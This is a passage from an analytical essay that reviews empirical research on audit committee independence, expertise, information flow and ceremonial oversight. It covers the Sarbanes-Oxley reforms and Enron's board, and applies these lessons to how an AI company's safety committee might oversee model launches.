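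The measure is limited because a chief executive who stays for fifteen years will outlast most directors, whether or not he chose their replacements. At a company whose founder still runs it, almost every outside director arrived after the chief executive, so the measure can't distinguish a loyal committee from a tough one. Older evidence on who picks directors is also mixed. Agrawal and Chadha treated a chief executive as picking the board if he sat on the nominating committee or the company had no such committee. By that standard, he picked the directors at 80 percent of restating companies and 82 percent of the others. A committee's behavior may depend on personal obligations that the formal nominating process doesn't show.

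In *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness in Substance Versus in Form*, Lisic, Neal and colleagues (2016) found that companies with more financial expertise on the audit committee generally had fewer internal control weaknesses. This benefit shrank as the chief executive became more powerful, and disappeared when the chief executive was powerful enough. The experts presumably still understood accounting, but they may have been unable to get straight answers or had little hope of winning an argument.

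In *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management*, Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2014) compared the status of audit committee members with that of management, using signs such as seats on other boards. Companies whose committees had both financial expertise and high relative status manipulated earnings less. The pressure on companies to appoint financial experts also coincided with a decline in committees' relative status. A company can satisfy an expertise rule by appointing a competent accountant whom the chief executive doesn't take seriously, and an AI company could do the same with a competent evaluation researcher.

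These four studies describe a weakness that is more worrying than a missing expert or an obvious insider, because outsiders can't easily see it. An AI company could publish the names and qualifications of its safety committee, and every member could look suitable even if they all owed their seats to the chief executive and spent their holidays with him. But the studies show the harm only on average, and some members can still say no to a chief executive who is their friend.

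### Good companies choose good committees

All of this evidence shares the problem that companies choose their committees and directors choose which companies to join. A chief executive who wants honest accounts has no reason to fear an expert on the audit committee, while one who plans to falsify them would rather have a friend. Honest companies would then have both better committees and better accounts, even if the committees did nothing.

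An example with invented numbers shows how large the illusion can be. Suppose 1,000 companies have careful managers and 1,000 have careless ones. One percent of the careful companies restate their accounts, and 5 percent of the careless ones do. Experts sit on the committees of 600 careful companies and 200 careless ones, and they have no effect on restatements.

| | Companies | Restatements | Rate |
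|---|---|---|---|
| With an expert | 800 | 16 | 2.0% |
| Without an expert | 1,200 | 44 | 3.7% |

A researcher who couldn't observe how careful the managers were would conclude that experts cut restatements by nearly half. Matching companies by size and industry wouldn't help, because careful and careless managers run companies of every size in every industry.

Agrawal and Chadha looked for signs of this problem. They reasoned that if well-managed companies were more likely to appoint experts, companies with experts should have been more profitable in the preceding years, and they weren't. This is only slightly reassuring, because the problem would come from differences in honesty, which profitability measures poorly. The gap they found is larger than the one in the example, so selection would have to be stronger than in the example to explain all of it.

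Selection can also happen when directors leave. *More than solely reactive* treats some audit committee directors as leaving in anticipation of a misstatement, before it becomes public. If the best-informed members leave first, a researcher who examines the committee just before the announcement will find a lack of expertise that the accounting problem caused. Agrawal and Chadha partly guarded against this by repeating their analysis on 109 companies whose committees they had measured before or during the first misstated year, and their results hardly changed.

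Other biases may instead hide a real benefit. A company that has just discovered a problem may appoint an expert to fix it, so the expert's arrival coincides with bad news. A good expert may also cause more restatements by finding old errors. With biases in both directions, the true effect of committees could be well above or below what the comparisons suggest.

Following the same company before and after a new director arrives can reduce the problem. *Audit committee accounting expertise and changes in financial reporting quality*, a dissertation from the University of Oregon, examined 1,590 appointments between 2003 and 2005. It predicted that reporting would improve after an accounting expert joined, especially at companies with strong governance or no previous accounting expert. Overall, it found no evidence of a change in quality. This is a strong reason not to take the earlier comparisons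 at face value, though one new member may need years to change a company's accounting, and other members may already have had much of her knowledge. Studies of legal changes avoid part of the problem because they examine companies that had to alter committees they might otherwise have left alone.

### What meeting counts miss

Researchers have studied information access far less than independence or expertise, mainly because companies don't publish what their directors know. Companies must disclose how often the audit committee met, so many studies use the number of meetings instead. Abbott and colleagues found fewer restatements at companies with more active committees, and treated activity as a sign of diligence. Lin and colleagues found no significant effect.

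The number of meetings measures how often directors had a chance to learn something, not whether they did. Suppose one committee meets twelve times a year and hears only a presentation from the finance chief. Another meets four times, but its members read the internal audit reports a week ahead and question the auditor with no managers in the room. The second committee almost certainly knows more, but it ranks far below the first by number of meetings.

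Committees also meet more often when something has gone wrong. A committee that discovers a suspicious contract may meet every week until it understands what happened, so a high meeting count can reflect either diligent directors or a company in trouble. A study that mixes these cases could find that meetings help, hurt or make no difference, depending on how many companies of each kind are in the sample.

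The number of meetings would be ambiguous for a safety committee too. If the committee met ten times in the month before a launch, its members may have been examining a dangerous result closely, or executives may have kept calling them back until they agreed. To tell which, an outsider would need to know who spoke to the members, which test results they saw and how long before the decision they saw them. A proxy statement contains none of this information.

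## What changed when the law required independent audit committees

The reforms that followed the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002 reduced the selection problem because companies had less freedom to choose their audit committees. Many companies already met the new standards, but the rest had to add or replace directors whether or not their managers wanted to.

This allows a comparison called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much the companies that had to change (the "forced" companies) improved, then subtract the improvement at the other companies over the same years. This removes the effect of anything that affected all companies equally, such as a recession, and of any lasting difference between the two groups, such as one having more complicated businesses. The method assumes that without the reform both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't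 observe that, but they can check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate before the reform.

### Restatements before and after

Kim, Segal and colleagues applied the method to restatements in *The Triangular Relationship between Audit Committee Characteristics, Audit Inputs, and Financial Reporting* (2012). Among 672 listed companies outside finance and utilities, they identified 108 with usable records whose audit committees fell short of at least one of three standards in 2002 and met it by 2005. They matched each one, year by year, with a company of similar size, profitability and share price volatility that had met all three standards in both years.

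The table gives the percentage of yearly accounts that the companies later restated, first for 2001–2003 and then for 2004–2006.

| Shortcoming in 2002 | Forced companies | Matched companies | Extra fall at forced companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No financial expert (26 companies) | 31.4 → 24.4 | 18.6 → 17.9 | 6.4 points |
| Fewer than three members (52) | 27.7 → 24.4 | 22.7 → 19.9 | 0.5 points |
| A member who was not independent (72) | 21.8 → 19.6 | 13.2 → 15.4 | 4.4 points |

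With so few companies, all three differences could easily be due to chance. The effect becomes clear only after adjustment for profitability, mergers and other features. Kim and colleagues estimated the odds that a company forced to change its committee restated a year's accounts when its match did not. After the reform, these odds fell by about 70 percent at companies that had lacked an expert and by about 15 percent at those that had lacked full independence. They did not change significantly at companies whose committees had only been too small.

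These adjusted estimates are probably less certain than they look, because the margin of error was calculated by grouping the data by year, and six years are too few for that to work well. Kim and colleagues also ran a version without matching, which used every company that had met the standards and allowed for repeated records from the same company. In that version, the extra fall was weak for the expert group and indistinguishable from zero for the other two.

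Kim and colleagues concluded that restatements fell because the committees themselves were detecting errors or deterring managers from making them. Better auditing might also have caused the fall, since companies forced to change their committees became more likely to hire an auditor that specialized in their industry, and some increased their audit fees more than their matches did. In the matched comparison, though, restatements fell whether or not a company had switched to a specialist. The evidence for the committees' own effect is stronger for expertise than for independence, because the fall linked to independence disappeared after accounting for changes in audit fees. Even for expertise, the analysis without matching found a fall only at companies that had also switched to a specialist auditor.

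Companies in the expert group also had more choice than the others, because the law didn't require them to appoint an expert. Those that did may have been trying to improve their accounts anyway. Kim and colleagues also counted former chief executives as experts, so the result doesn't show that accountants in particular made the difference.

The fall could also come from new committees finding old errors. A year counts as restated if the company later corrects its accounts for that year. If a new committee arrives in 2004 and finds errors in the 2002 accounts, the company's record before the reform gets worse, and its later record looks better by comparison. The committee would then deserve credit for finding old mistakes rather than preventing new ones.

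### When added outsiders helped

In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used the same reforms to study whether outside directors improved a company's performance, rather than the accuracy of its accounts. Performance improved after outsiders joined the board of a company that was easy to learn about, and got worse after they joined one that was hard to learn about.

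A draft of *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007) explains the method in detail, though its figures may differ from the published ones. Of the 2,897 companies it covers, 36 percent did not have a fully independent audit committee in 2000. Over the next five years, these companies raised the share of outsiders on the whole board by about 11 percentage points more than the others did. Duchin and colleagues then related performance to the part of each board's change that the law could explain, excluding changes companies might have made for their own reasons.

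The researchers used stock analysts' profit forecasts to estimate how hard each company was to learn about. A company counted as hard to learn about if few analysts followed it, if their forecasts were badly wrong, or if they disagreed with each other.

At the companies that outsiders could learn about most easily, a 10 percentage point increase in outsiders' share of board seats raised the return on assets (operating profit as a percentage of assets) by 2.9 percentage points. At the companies that were hardest to learn about, the same increase lowered the return by 3.9 points. The ratio of a company's market value to its assets rose by 19 percent in the first group and fell by 31 percent in the second. There was no clear effect on average across all companies, which may be why earlier researchers found little connection between boards and performance.

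These effects are suspiciously large. The average return on assets in the sample was only about 15 percent, and it is hard to believe that one director in ten could change a company's value by a fifth, let alone by nearly a third.

*The Trouble with Instruments* (Atanasov and Black, 2021) found a more basic problem. When the comparison was limited to similar companies, the law no longer predicted a significant difference in board changes between those it forced to change and those it did not. The method needs that difference to estimate an effect. The two groups had also followed different trends before the reform, in performance or other important features. Atanasov and Black cite comments that Duchin and colleagues posted in 2015 on an earlier version, but still consider the method unusable. The result on information costs is therefore better treated as a plausible idea that fits the theory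 of boards than as a measured effect.

### Whether companies became more open

Managers affect how hard it is to learn about a company, because they decide how much to disclose. In 2003 the SEC approved stock exchange rules that required most listed companies to have boards with a majority of independent directors. In *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014) tested whether companies that had to change their boards also became more transparent. They compared 543 companies that fell short of the majority rule in 2000 with 1,396 that already met it. By 2004 the average share of independent directors had risen from 40 to 58 percent in the first group and from 72 to 74 percent in the second.

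Armstrong and colleagues mainly measured how unevenly investors were informed, using the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell shares. Dealers widen this gap when they fear that some customers know more than they do. The typical increase in independent directors reduced the part of the gap due to that fear by an estimated 6 percent or so. Managers also published profit forecasts more often, and more analysts followed the companies. Outsiders therefore learned more about these companies, but the quality of accruals did not change significantly, so there was no clear sign that the accounts themselves improved.

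Companies with a majority owner were exempt from the majority rule but still had to obey Sarbanes-Oxley. Armstrong and colleagues matched 328 of them with 328 similar companies that were not exempt, to separate the rule's effect from that of the other reforms. The measure of uneven information fell significantly more at the companies that were not exempt. This is the most convincing check in any of the three studies, because both groups faced the other reforms.

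The timing is less reassuring, because on seven of eight measures more than half of the estimated improvement came in the first two years of the period, before the SEC approved the rule in November 2003. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that some companies became more transparent early because good outside directors would not join a board that withheld information from them. But the companies that the rule forced to change may have been getting more transparent anyway. Atanasov and Black say their objections also apply to other studies of these reforms.

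How a company complied also seems to have mattered. Uneven information fell more at companies that enlarged their boards, typically by adding about two independent directors, than at companies that shrank them, mainly by removing insiders and directors with ties to the company. It also fell more where the audit committee had to become fully independent at the same time. Companies chose how to comply, so the comparison between boards that grew and boards that shrank is weak evidence, but it suggests that adding new people who ask questions may do more good than removing insiders.

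Some managers may have resisted. The rule improved the precision of managers' profit forecasts less at companies where insiders owned at least 20 percent of the shares, or where more of the independent directors had been appointed during the current chief executive's tenure. Most of the other measures showed no such difference.

### Why forced companies may have improved anyway

Both groups also had to follow Sarbanes-Oxley's rules on internal controls and certified accounts, so Kim and colleagues expected the effects of those rules to cancel out. They cancel out only if both groups gained equally. A company with a weak audit committee probably had weak controls too, and so had more to gain from fixing them. The comparison would then count the gains from the new controls as an effect of the committee.

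The companies forced to change were also different beforehand. In Armstrong and colleagues' sample, they were smaller and younger and had more volatile share prices. In Kim and colleagues' raw figures, companies without an expert or a fully independent committee restated their accounts much more often before the reform than the companies they were matched with. If part of that gap was bad luck, the gap would have shrunk even without new directors.

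A few companies can also produce most of a result. An earlier study of the same exchange rules found that chief executives' pay fell 17 percent more at forced companies than at others. In *CEO Compensation and Board Structure Revisited*, Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan (2012) traced 74 percent of that difference to two of the 865 companies. Kim and colleagues' strongest result comes from 26 forced companies, so it could easily have the same weakness.

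A company could obey the law without giving up much control. *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (Wintoki and Xi, 2019) found that companies replaced insiders with outside directors who had social connections to management. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) also describes companies reclassifying directors, which it treats as partly window dressing. The averages in these studies mix such companies with ones that made a real change, so they may understate what truly independent directors achieved.

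Even a perfect estimate would apply only to ordinary listed companies. Armstrong and colleagues excluded companies with a majority owner or special voting shares from their main sample, a rule that would exclude Alphabet and Meta. The estimates also come from companies that had to change. An AI lab that sets up a safety committee voluntarily can choose its members and powers to suit itself, so the selection problem returns.

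### What information costs imply for an AI lab

None of these studies observed a decision about an AI model, so applying them to a lab is inference. Duchin and colleagues' measure could also mislead if applied directly to a lab. A lab would count as easy to learn about if analysts could predict its revenue accurately, even if they knew nothing about whether its next model could help someone build a weapon.

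Outside directors probably find it very hard to become informed about safety. The facts are technical, so a director without the right training may need help just to understand a test result. The facts are also secret. Armstrong and colleagues argue that directors check what managers tell them in private against public information, because auditors, regulators and analysts scrutinize that information. A lab may have good reasons not to publish the details of a dangerous ability or a security flaw, but its outside directors then have less to check management's account against.

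The facts also go out of date quickly. Suppose a director needs 40 hours to understand the evidence on one model. If the lab releases a major model every four months and most of the evidence is new each time, keeping up takes her 120 hours a year. At a company whose business hardly changes, she might spend 40 hours in the first year and 10 a year after that. A director who is well informed when she joins the committee can therefore be poorly informed a year later, even though her qualifications haven't changed.

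If the idea behind Duchin and colleagues' result is right, adding outsiders to a safety committee without making it easier for them to learn about the lab could make its decisions worse. But the study measured performance by profits and share price, and a committee that rightly stops a dangerous launch may lower both. The study is therefore a reason to worry about uninformed outsiders, but it can't show that a lab would be safer with insiders in charge.

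Armstrong and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because they suggest that a company can become easier to understand when its directors need it to be. They found only modest evidence that harder-to-understand companies improved less. If some companies did open up early to attract outsiders, a candidate for a safety committee may have the most bargaining power before she accepts the seat. She could ask to see the last model's test reports and talk to the people who ran the tests, and decline to join if the lab refuses.

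## Experiments and interviews with audit committee members

Company records show who sat on an audit committee and what later happened to the accounts, but not how the members reached a decision. To study those decisions, some researchers have given members an invented dispute and asked whose side they would take. Others have interviewed members and the people who report to them. Both methods have weaknesses, because taking sides in an invented dispute has no consequences for the member, and few people describe themselves as lazy or timid. But they are the closest available evidence of what part-time directors do when an executive and an expert disagree.

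### Judging an invented dispute

In *The effects of corporate governance experience and financial-reporting and audit knowledge*, DeZoort and Salterio (2001) gave 68 audit committee members a written case in which management and the auditor disagree about an accounting policy. The auditor argues for "substance over form", meaning that the accounts should reflect what a transaction does, even if its legal paperwork would allow a different treatment. The members also took several tests of knowledge and ability.

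Members with more experience as independent directors gave the auditor more support in its dispute with management. Members who had been directors and senior managers at the same time tended to support management. DeZoort and Salterio took this as a reason to have only independent directors on audit committees, but independence rules may not solve the problem. The company in the case was fictional, so the members had no loyalty to its executives. Those with management experience probably found it easier to see the dispute as a manager would. Independence rules don't necessarily exclude such people, because the chief executive of one company can count as independent on the board of another.

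Members who better understood the nature and purpose of an audit also supported the auditor more. But Singtokul (2010), in *Experience, Episodic Knowledge and Judgment in an Audit Committee Member Task*, points out that knowledge of financial reporting, the ability to understand and analyze accounts, made no difference in this experiment. By analogy, a director might know a great deal about how AI models work and still misjudge a warning because she doesn't know what a safety evaluation can establish.

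DeZoort, Hermanson and Houston (2003) asked audit committee members whether they would support a correction that the auditor wanted to make to the accounts. According to Singtokul, support was higher when managers had a strong incentive to manipulate the results, for example near the end of the fiscal year, and when the auditor argued for the correction consistently. It is reasonable to give less support to an inconsistent auditor, who may be giving in to pressure, but doing the same with an evaluation team could mislead a safety committee. A good evaluation team will sometimes change its mind after running more tests, and an executive could use the change to discredit the team.

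Members who had worked in public accounting were less likely to recommend the correction, the opposite of what most people would expect. Their written explanations suggest that they thought the amount was immaterial, meaning too small to matter to investors, and they may have been right. These experiments treat support for the auditor as a sign of an effective committee, but an auditor can be wrong, and a committee that always agreed with the auditor would get a perfect score without thinking. DeZoort (2018) lists grants for this line of research from the Audit Committee Institute of KPMG, a large audit firm, and audit firms naturally like committees that support auditors. The grants are another reason to question this measure of success, though they don't make the results wrong.

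DeZoort and colleagues repeated the experiment after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and published the results in 2008. Support for the auditor was significantly higher, and the increase came from the members with public accounting experience. These accountants probably hadn't learned much more about materiality in a few years. Singtokul suggests that they felt more responsible for resolving the dispute and had become more cautious. The scandals at the time may have affected them as much as the law did. In either case, an expert's recommendations seem to depend partly on what she expects to be blamed for, so appointing one to a safety committee doesn't determine how she will use her knowledge.

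Listing rules require one financial expert on the audit committee and allow the other members to be only financially literate. *Evaluating financial reporting quality* (McDaniel, Martin and Maines, 2002) compared the two kinds of member, using audit managers as the experts and graduates of an executive business program as the literate group. The literate group was more likely to raise concerns about prominent, one-off events, while the experts were more likely to question less prominent items that recur every year. If a safety committee split in a similar way, the generalists might ask about bioweapons while the specialist asks whether the testers gave the model enough time and the right tools. If the testers did not, a reassuring result on bioweapons may be worthless.

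### Experience created in a laboratory

The members in these studies chose their own careers, so those who chose auditing may have differed from the others to begin with. Singtokul reduced this problem by creating the experience in the laboratory. Some students first played an auditor or a manager in a game about financial reporting, in which the manager could report aggressively and the auditor could decide whether to accept the report. A control group skipped the game. All the students then acted as audit committee members and judged disputes between an auditor and a manager.

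Students who had played the auditor supported the auditor more, especially if they had been diligent in the game. Playing an aggressive manager also increased support for the auditor, but playing a conservative one made no significant difference. Someone who has pushed up a number herself may be better at noticing when others do it. However, the students chose how diligent or aggressive to be, so the comparisons within each role may partly reflect their personalities.

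The result for aggressive managers seems to conflict with DeZoort and Salterio's finding that senior managers side with management. The results may differ because the students stopped being managers when the game ended, while the executives returned to their management jobs. Obermire interviewed 26 audit committee members for *Audit Committee Members' Social Identities and Corporate Governance Roles* (2016) and found that their past careers influenced how they saw their role and how strongly they identified with the company's management. She had expected former auditors to see themselves mainly as monitors and chief executives to see themselves more as management's partners.

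An AI company could therefore benefit from a safety committee member who once rushed products to market and knows how teams get around tests, but she might still see a delay as a failure.

### What a written case leaves out

Participants in these experiments decide alone, while a real committee member has to argue with colleagues, often in front of a chief executive she will meet again next quarter. If she objects too often, she may lose her seat and get a reputation that keeps her off other boards. If she forces the company to cut its reported profit, the share price may fall, and she may own some of the shares. Participants responding to a written case face none of this, so the experiments probably overstate how often members would oppose management. They could sometimes understate it, because a real member also has to worry about lawsuits and may gain confidence from a colleague who shares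 her doubts.

The cases also give every participant both sides of the dispute. In a real company, the finance chief and the auditor may have reached a compromise weeks earlier, and the committee may never learn that they disagreed. *Assessing Audit Committee Effectiveness* (Pandit, 2025) cites a 2002 review which found that committees got much of their information second-hand, from managers and auditors, and that earlier research had not examined whether this made them less effective. The experiments can't fill this gap because they test only how participants judge information they have already been given.

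### What auditors say about committees

Auditors are useful witnesses because they see many committees and report to them directly. In interviews in 1999 and 2000, 36 auditors said they considered management the main driver of corporate governance, which is surprising if the purpose of governance is to keep managers in check. After Sarbanes-Oxley, 30 audit managers and partners from three of the four largest firms said that committees had become substantially more active and diligent, and had more expertise and power.

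The American Accounting Association's *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process Revisited* summarizes more recent interviews with 21 partners at the four largest firms, who had nearly 27 years of experience on average. They too thought that committees had become more diligent, independent and capable. But they also said that the chief executive or chief financial officer often has the most influence in practice over hiring and firing the auditor, even though Sarbanes-Oxley gave this power to the committee. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee's power is formal authority and the executive's influence is real authority.

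Fees seem to follow the same pattern. Accounting Today's *Audit Committees Found to Have Little Influence on Audit Fees* describes a study in which finance chiefs often still had significant influence over fee negotiations. The researchers warned that the rules may give investors "a false sense of security."

The partners' comments about management's influence are more convincing than their praise. An auditor has commercial reasons to praise the committees that hire him, but he gains nothing by admitting that the executives he audits may decide whether he keeps the job.

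The same problem could arise if an AI company gave its safety committee the right to choose outside testers. The company's researchers would work with the testers every day, know which ones were easy to deal with, and probably draw up the shortlist. The committee would then choose among candidates whom the people under review had already approved.

### Substance and ceremony

Oversight is ceremonial when a committee performs the expected tasks without affecting what the company does. The members meet, read, ask questions and sign, but the accounts would have been the same without their review.

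Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2009), in *The Audit Committee Oversight Process*, interviewed 42 audit committee members at American public companies to compare two theories. Agency theory predicts that a committee will monitor managers on behalf of shareholders. Institutional theory predicts that companies will copy practices that make them look respectable, whether or not the practices work. The researchers examined six areas of the committee's work and found both real monitoring and ceremony in every one. Many members tried hard to monitor effectively and to stay off ceremonial committees. Answers also differed between members with and without accounting expertise, and between those appointed before and after Sarbanes-Oxley.

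A committee can therefore do some of its tasks seriously and others only ceremonially. A safety committee might examine a company's cybersecurity closely but accept its account of a model's dangerous abilities without checking it, perhaps because one member used to run a security team and no member has designed an evaluation.

Questions are the hardest part of a meeting to classify as scrutiny or performance. Gendron, Bédard and Gosselin (2004) interviewed people who attended audit committee meetings at three Canadian companies and found that much of the members' work was asking challenging questions and judging the answers. But *The "Generalized Other" or How to Make its Voice Heard* (Compernolle and Richard, 2009) describes earlier research by Laura Spira in which questions were partly a performance. Managers had written answers ready for some questions and had anticipated others. When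 a question surprised them and they answered it well, everyone felt more comfortable, and the answer served as proof that the committee worked.

So even a surprising question can be ceremonial if no answer would change the decision. This is another reason for a safety committee to set its launch criteria before testing begins.

Compernolle and Richard interviewed 27 people who attended audit committee meetings at large French companies to find out whether directors do more than ask questions. They spoke to eight directors, eight external auditors, seven people in charge of internal audit and four finance chiefs. Directors mostly expressed opinions as suggestions in conversation, because neither managers nor auditors expected them to have a view. New committees tended to begin with a forced politeness that caused mistrust. The chair could change this by holding informal meetings and showing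 that she was willing to listen.

Suggestions could still work, because others in the room learned to consider what the directors would think. That may be enough to get a clearer note in the accounts, but it is much less likely to delay a launch, which would cost the company far more. A committee that has only ever made suggestions might find its first refusal very difficult.

Company disclosures give outsiders little chance of telling the two kinds of oversight apart. *Imitation without Intention*, based on interviews with committee members, investors and people who prepare disclosures, found that companies rarely go beyond standard industry recommendations to explain their own committee's qualifications, its training or how its oversight of risk is changing.

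### How information reaches the committee

Free, Trotman and Trotman (2021) interviewed 24 people for *How Audit Committee Chairs Address Information-Processing Barriers*, a study of how experienced chairs help their committees work. They treat a committee as a group that must gather, share and properly discuss information, and any of these steps can fail. A member may learn something important over lunch and not mention it, or she may mention it and nobody follows it up. Other interviewees describe practical arrangements that can prevent some of these failures, though each arrangement creates a new risk.

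Tapestry Networks, a firm that brings audit committee chairs together, reports in *Effective audit committee leadership* (2020) that chairs often start preparing well before a meeting. They consult managers, other directors and the external auditor, decide which topics matter most, and budget the time. They also coach executives on how to present. Chairs consider control of the agenda important because whoever has it can leave the most awkward item for the last ten minutes.

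Another Tapestry Networks report, *Audit committee leadership practices* (2024), describes setting the agenda in two stages so that members can add topics during the year. Some committees also hold separate sessions for unresolved issues. A safety committee needs this flexibility even more, because a model can become dangerous between quarterly meetings.

*More Perspectives from the Audit Committee* (Lynn, 2026) summarizes a report by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors. Audit committee members generally considered the quality of their meeting papers adequate, but the volume could be overwhelming. They wanted short summaries, with details in appendices and changes highlighted, ideally about a week before the meeting. Their attention tended to fade when a topic was repetitive or highly technical.

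A week's notice would be hard to arrange before a launch. If an evaluation gives a worrying result five days before the planned release, the committee's papers will already have gone out, and they will describe the model as safer than the new result suggests. The committee needs a rule that a late result postpones the decision, or executives will benefit from running the most worrying tests last. Summaries are also risky because whoever writes them decides which of the 300 pages the directors will read.

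Members know that they are sometimes poorly informed. The NC State ERM Initiative, summarizing a 2009 article, reports that audit committee members rated their oversight lowest for technology risk, fraud risk, the financial crisis and other major risks to the company, and felt that they received inadequate information in those areas. They might have blamed the information to excuse poor work, but they could also plausibly have done worse where they knew less.

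**Private contact with the auditor.** The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, spoke to more than 250 chairs for its *2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2026). The chairs valued frequent contact with the auditor, including calls before meetings, sessions without managers and unplanned conversations. Several liked the lead auditor to call between meetings about a new problem. Such a call lets the auditor raise the problem while there is still time to act.

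These calls usually go to the chair, so the other members may know much less. If an evaluator tells the chair of a safety committee about a bad result and an executive then reassures her, her colleagues may never hear of it. A short written note to all the members after each call would largely prevent this, though evaluators may speak less freely if they know someone is taking notes.

About 65 percent of the chairs had read the latest PCAOB inspection report on their audit firm or related public information. But many chairs learned about inspections mainly from the audit firm itself, which often presented the findings in slides or summaries. This is a weakness because an auditor is unlikely to be the best judge of which criticisms of its own work to include.

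Audit committees usually get information from below senior management through internal audit and employee hotlines. Many chairs who spoke to the PCAOB considered hotlines important for detecting fraud and regularly reviewed hotline reports. Many people interviewed for the Center for Audit Quality thought internal audit could contribute more; some internal audit teams still concentrated on day-to-day operations. Cunningham, Hayne and colleagues found that heads of internal audit could suggest thorough ways to evaluate a company's governance, including below the top executives, but that companies' actual evaluations were often piecemeal.

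A hotline works best for an employee who knows that something is wrong. An engineer at an AI company may only suspect that a test was too easy, and she is unlikely to file an anonymous complaint about that. She might mention it if a director asked her directly with few others in the room. One audit committee member told Tapestry Networks that 28 managers had attended his last committee meeting. Some members like large meetings because they get to know rising executives, but few engineers would contradict their boss in front of that many managers.

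The partners in the American Accounting Association's summary said that managers and auditors typically resolve contentious accounting issues before they reach the audit committee. The committee may still influence how those issues are resolved. Suppose an auditor raises 20 objections in a year and settles 18 of them with the finance chief, so the committee sees only two. If the finance chief gave way on most of the 18 because he expected the committee to support the auditor, the committee had a large effect without intervening. If the auditor gave way because he feared losing the client, it had none.

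To tell the difference, an audit committee would have to ask for a list of the settled disputes that showed what each side first wanted. A safety committee could likewise ask for the evaluators' first draft along with the final report, and for an explanation of any warning left out of the final version. Evaluators might respond by softening the first draft, so the committee would also have to talk to them.

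*Audit committee effectiveness* (Turley and Zaman, 2007) is a case study that included a committee chair, auditors, internal auditors and senior managers. It similarly found that the committee's impact depended on informal networks among these people, which a count of formal meetings also does not include.

### Taking on an unfamiliar risk

Audit committees have recently had to oversee subjects that most of their members never studied, which makes them more like safety committees. In *Redefining Perceived Boundaries*, Cunningham, Stein and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 audit committee members, each from a different American public company, about risks that were new to boards' agendas.

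All 29 interviewees discussed cybersecurity, and 17 of their committees had taken responsibility for it. Ten of the 17 had done so reluctantly, because the board treated the audit committee as the default choice. Across the risks in the study, committees that wanted the job were more likely to seek training in the subject, while reluctant ones were more likely to rely on expertise they already had or pick up the subject during other training. The reluctant committees had little financial reason to do more, since by 2021 the average pay of audit committee chairs at these companies was within 1 percent of what the other main committee chairs received.

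Some boards instead had the full board oversee a major risk. Members warned that directors may then struggle to study it in depth, because full board meetings are already crowded. An AI company risks the first problem if it gives safety to an existing committee, and the second if it leaves safety to the full board.

Committees also tend to learn about cybersecurity from people they are supposed to question. The partners in the American Accounting Association's summary said that committees often rely on auditors to teach them about it. The Center for Audit Quality's report found that boards rely on senior management and outside consultants instead of appointing dedicated experts, because the field changes so fast. AI safety also changes fast, and a director who learns about it only from the company's head of research will probably come to see the company's tests as normal. She needs to learn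 from at least one person who doesn't work for the company and would have designed the tests differently.

### Where the interviews and the records disagree

People who deal with audit committees say the committees improved greatly after Sarbanes-Oxley, but company records support a much smaller claim. Armstrong and colleagues found no significant change in accrual quality at companies that had to add independent directors, and the evidence on restatements was fragile. Some real improvements may be too small or private for these measures to detect. But interviewees may also have noticed longer meetings and better questions and assumed that the accounts had improved too.

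The evidence on accounting experts also conflicts. In several comparisons, companies with accounting experts on the committee had fewer restatements, but in the 2003 experiment accountants were less willing to correct the accounts. Both findings could be true if experts ignore small errors and concentrate on the large ones that lead to restatements. The comparisons could also be misleading if honest companies are more likely to choose experts. The experiment can't show which explanation is right because it offered members only one correction to accept or reject.

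Interviews with audit committee members may overstate how well their committees work. A member could be sued for approving accounts she didn't understand, so she has reason not to admit it, even to a researcher who promises confidentiality. She may also remember the one time she challenged the finance chief and forget the many times she didn't. And members of the worst committees are probably the least likely to agree to an interview.

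Cunningham, Stein and colleagues tried to limit exaggeration by asking for detailed examples, and they were somewhat reassured that members often described the negative side of the job. But members can complain about a heavy workload without admitting to poor oversight. About 62 percent of the interviewees had been partners at audit firms, so they also knew which answers would suggest good oversight.

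Who gets interviewed also affects the findings. Chairs made up 86 percent of that sample and all of the PCAOB's, and it is not surprising that chairs say a good chair makes a big difference. But Compernolle and Richard reached the same conclusion, and only four of their 27 interviewees were audit committee chairs. Most of the others worked for the companies or audited them, and had no reason to flatter the chair in a confidential interview.

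## Failures at Enron and Boeing

Directors can leave embarrassing facts out of an interview with a researcher more easily than they can hide them from investigators with subpoenas. After the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected over a million pages of documents and interviewed 13 past and present directors. Its report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), covers individual meetings of an audit committee that approved false accounts. Lawsuits over the aircraft maker Boeing give a less complete view of a board that had no committee for its most serious risk.

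### Enron's audit committee

The committee had six members in 2001. Robert Jaedicke, its chair for more than ten years, was a former accounting professor and dean emeritus of Stanford's business school. John Wakeham, a British lord, was a chartered accountant who chaired another company's audit committee. The subcommittee thought only one of the six, John Mendelsohn, had limited familiarity with complex accounting. A researcher coding Enron's proxy statement for financial expertise would have recorded an expert on the committee.

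Independence was weaker. Three of the six had financial ties to Enron beyond their board pay:

- Wakeham received a consulting retainer of $6,000 a month.
- Mendelsohn had served as president of a cancer center to which Enron and its chairman, Kenneth Lay, gave nearly $600,000 over five years.
- Wendy Gramm worked for a university research center. Enron and Lay's foundation had given the center and its university more than $50,000 since 1996.

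Today's rules would bar Wakeham's retainer, but their ban on fees probably doesn't cover donations to a member's employer. The subcommittee listed no such financial ties for Jaedicke. But every Enron director earned about $350,000 a year in cash and stock, more than twice the national average, which gave them a reason to protect both their seats and the share price.

The committee received warnings. At a 90-minute meeting in February 1999, partners from Arthur Andersen, Enron's external auditor, gave it a one-page chart of four accounting issues, each with at least one "high" risk rating. In his notes, the lead partner, David Duncan, wrote that Andersen was "on board with all of these" but that many "push limits". A colleague's lawyer later confirmed that Duncan had told the committee this, though Jaedicke didn't recall it. By 2002 both sides had reason to remember the meeting in their own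 favor, but the chart survives. No committee member objected or asked for a second opinion. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

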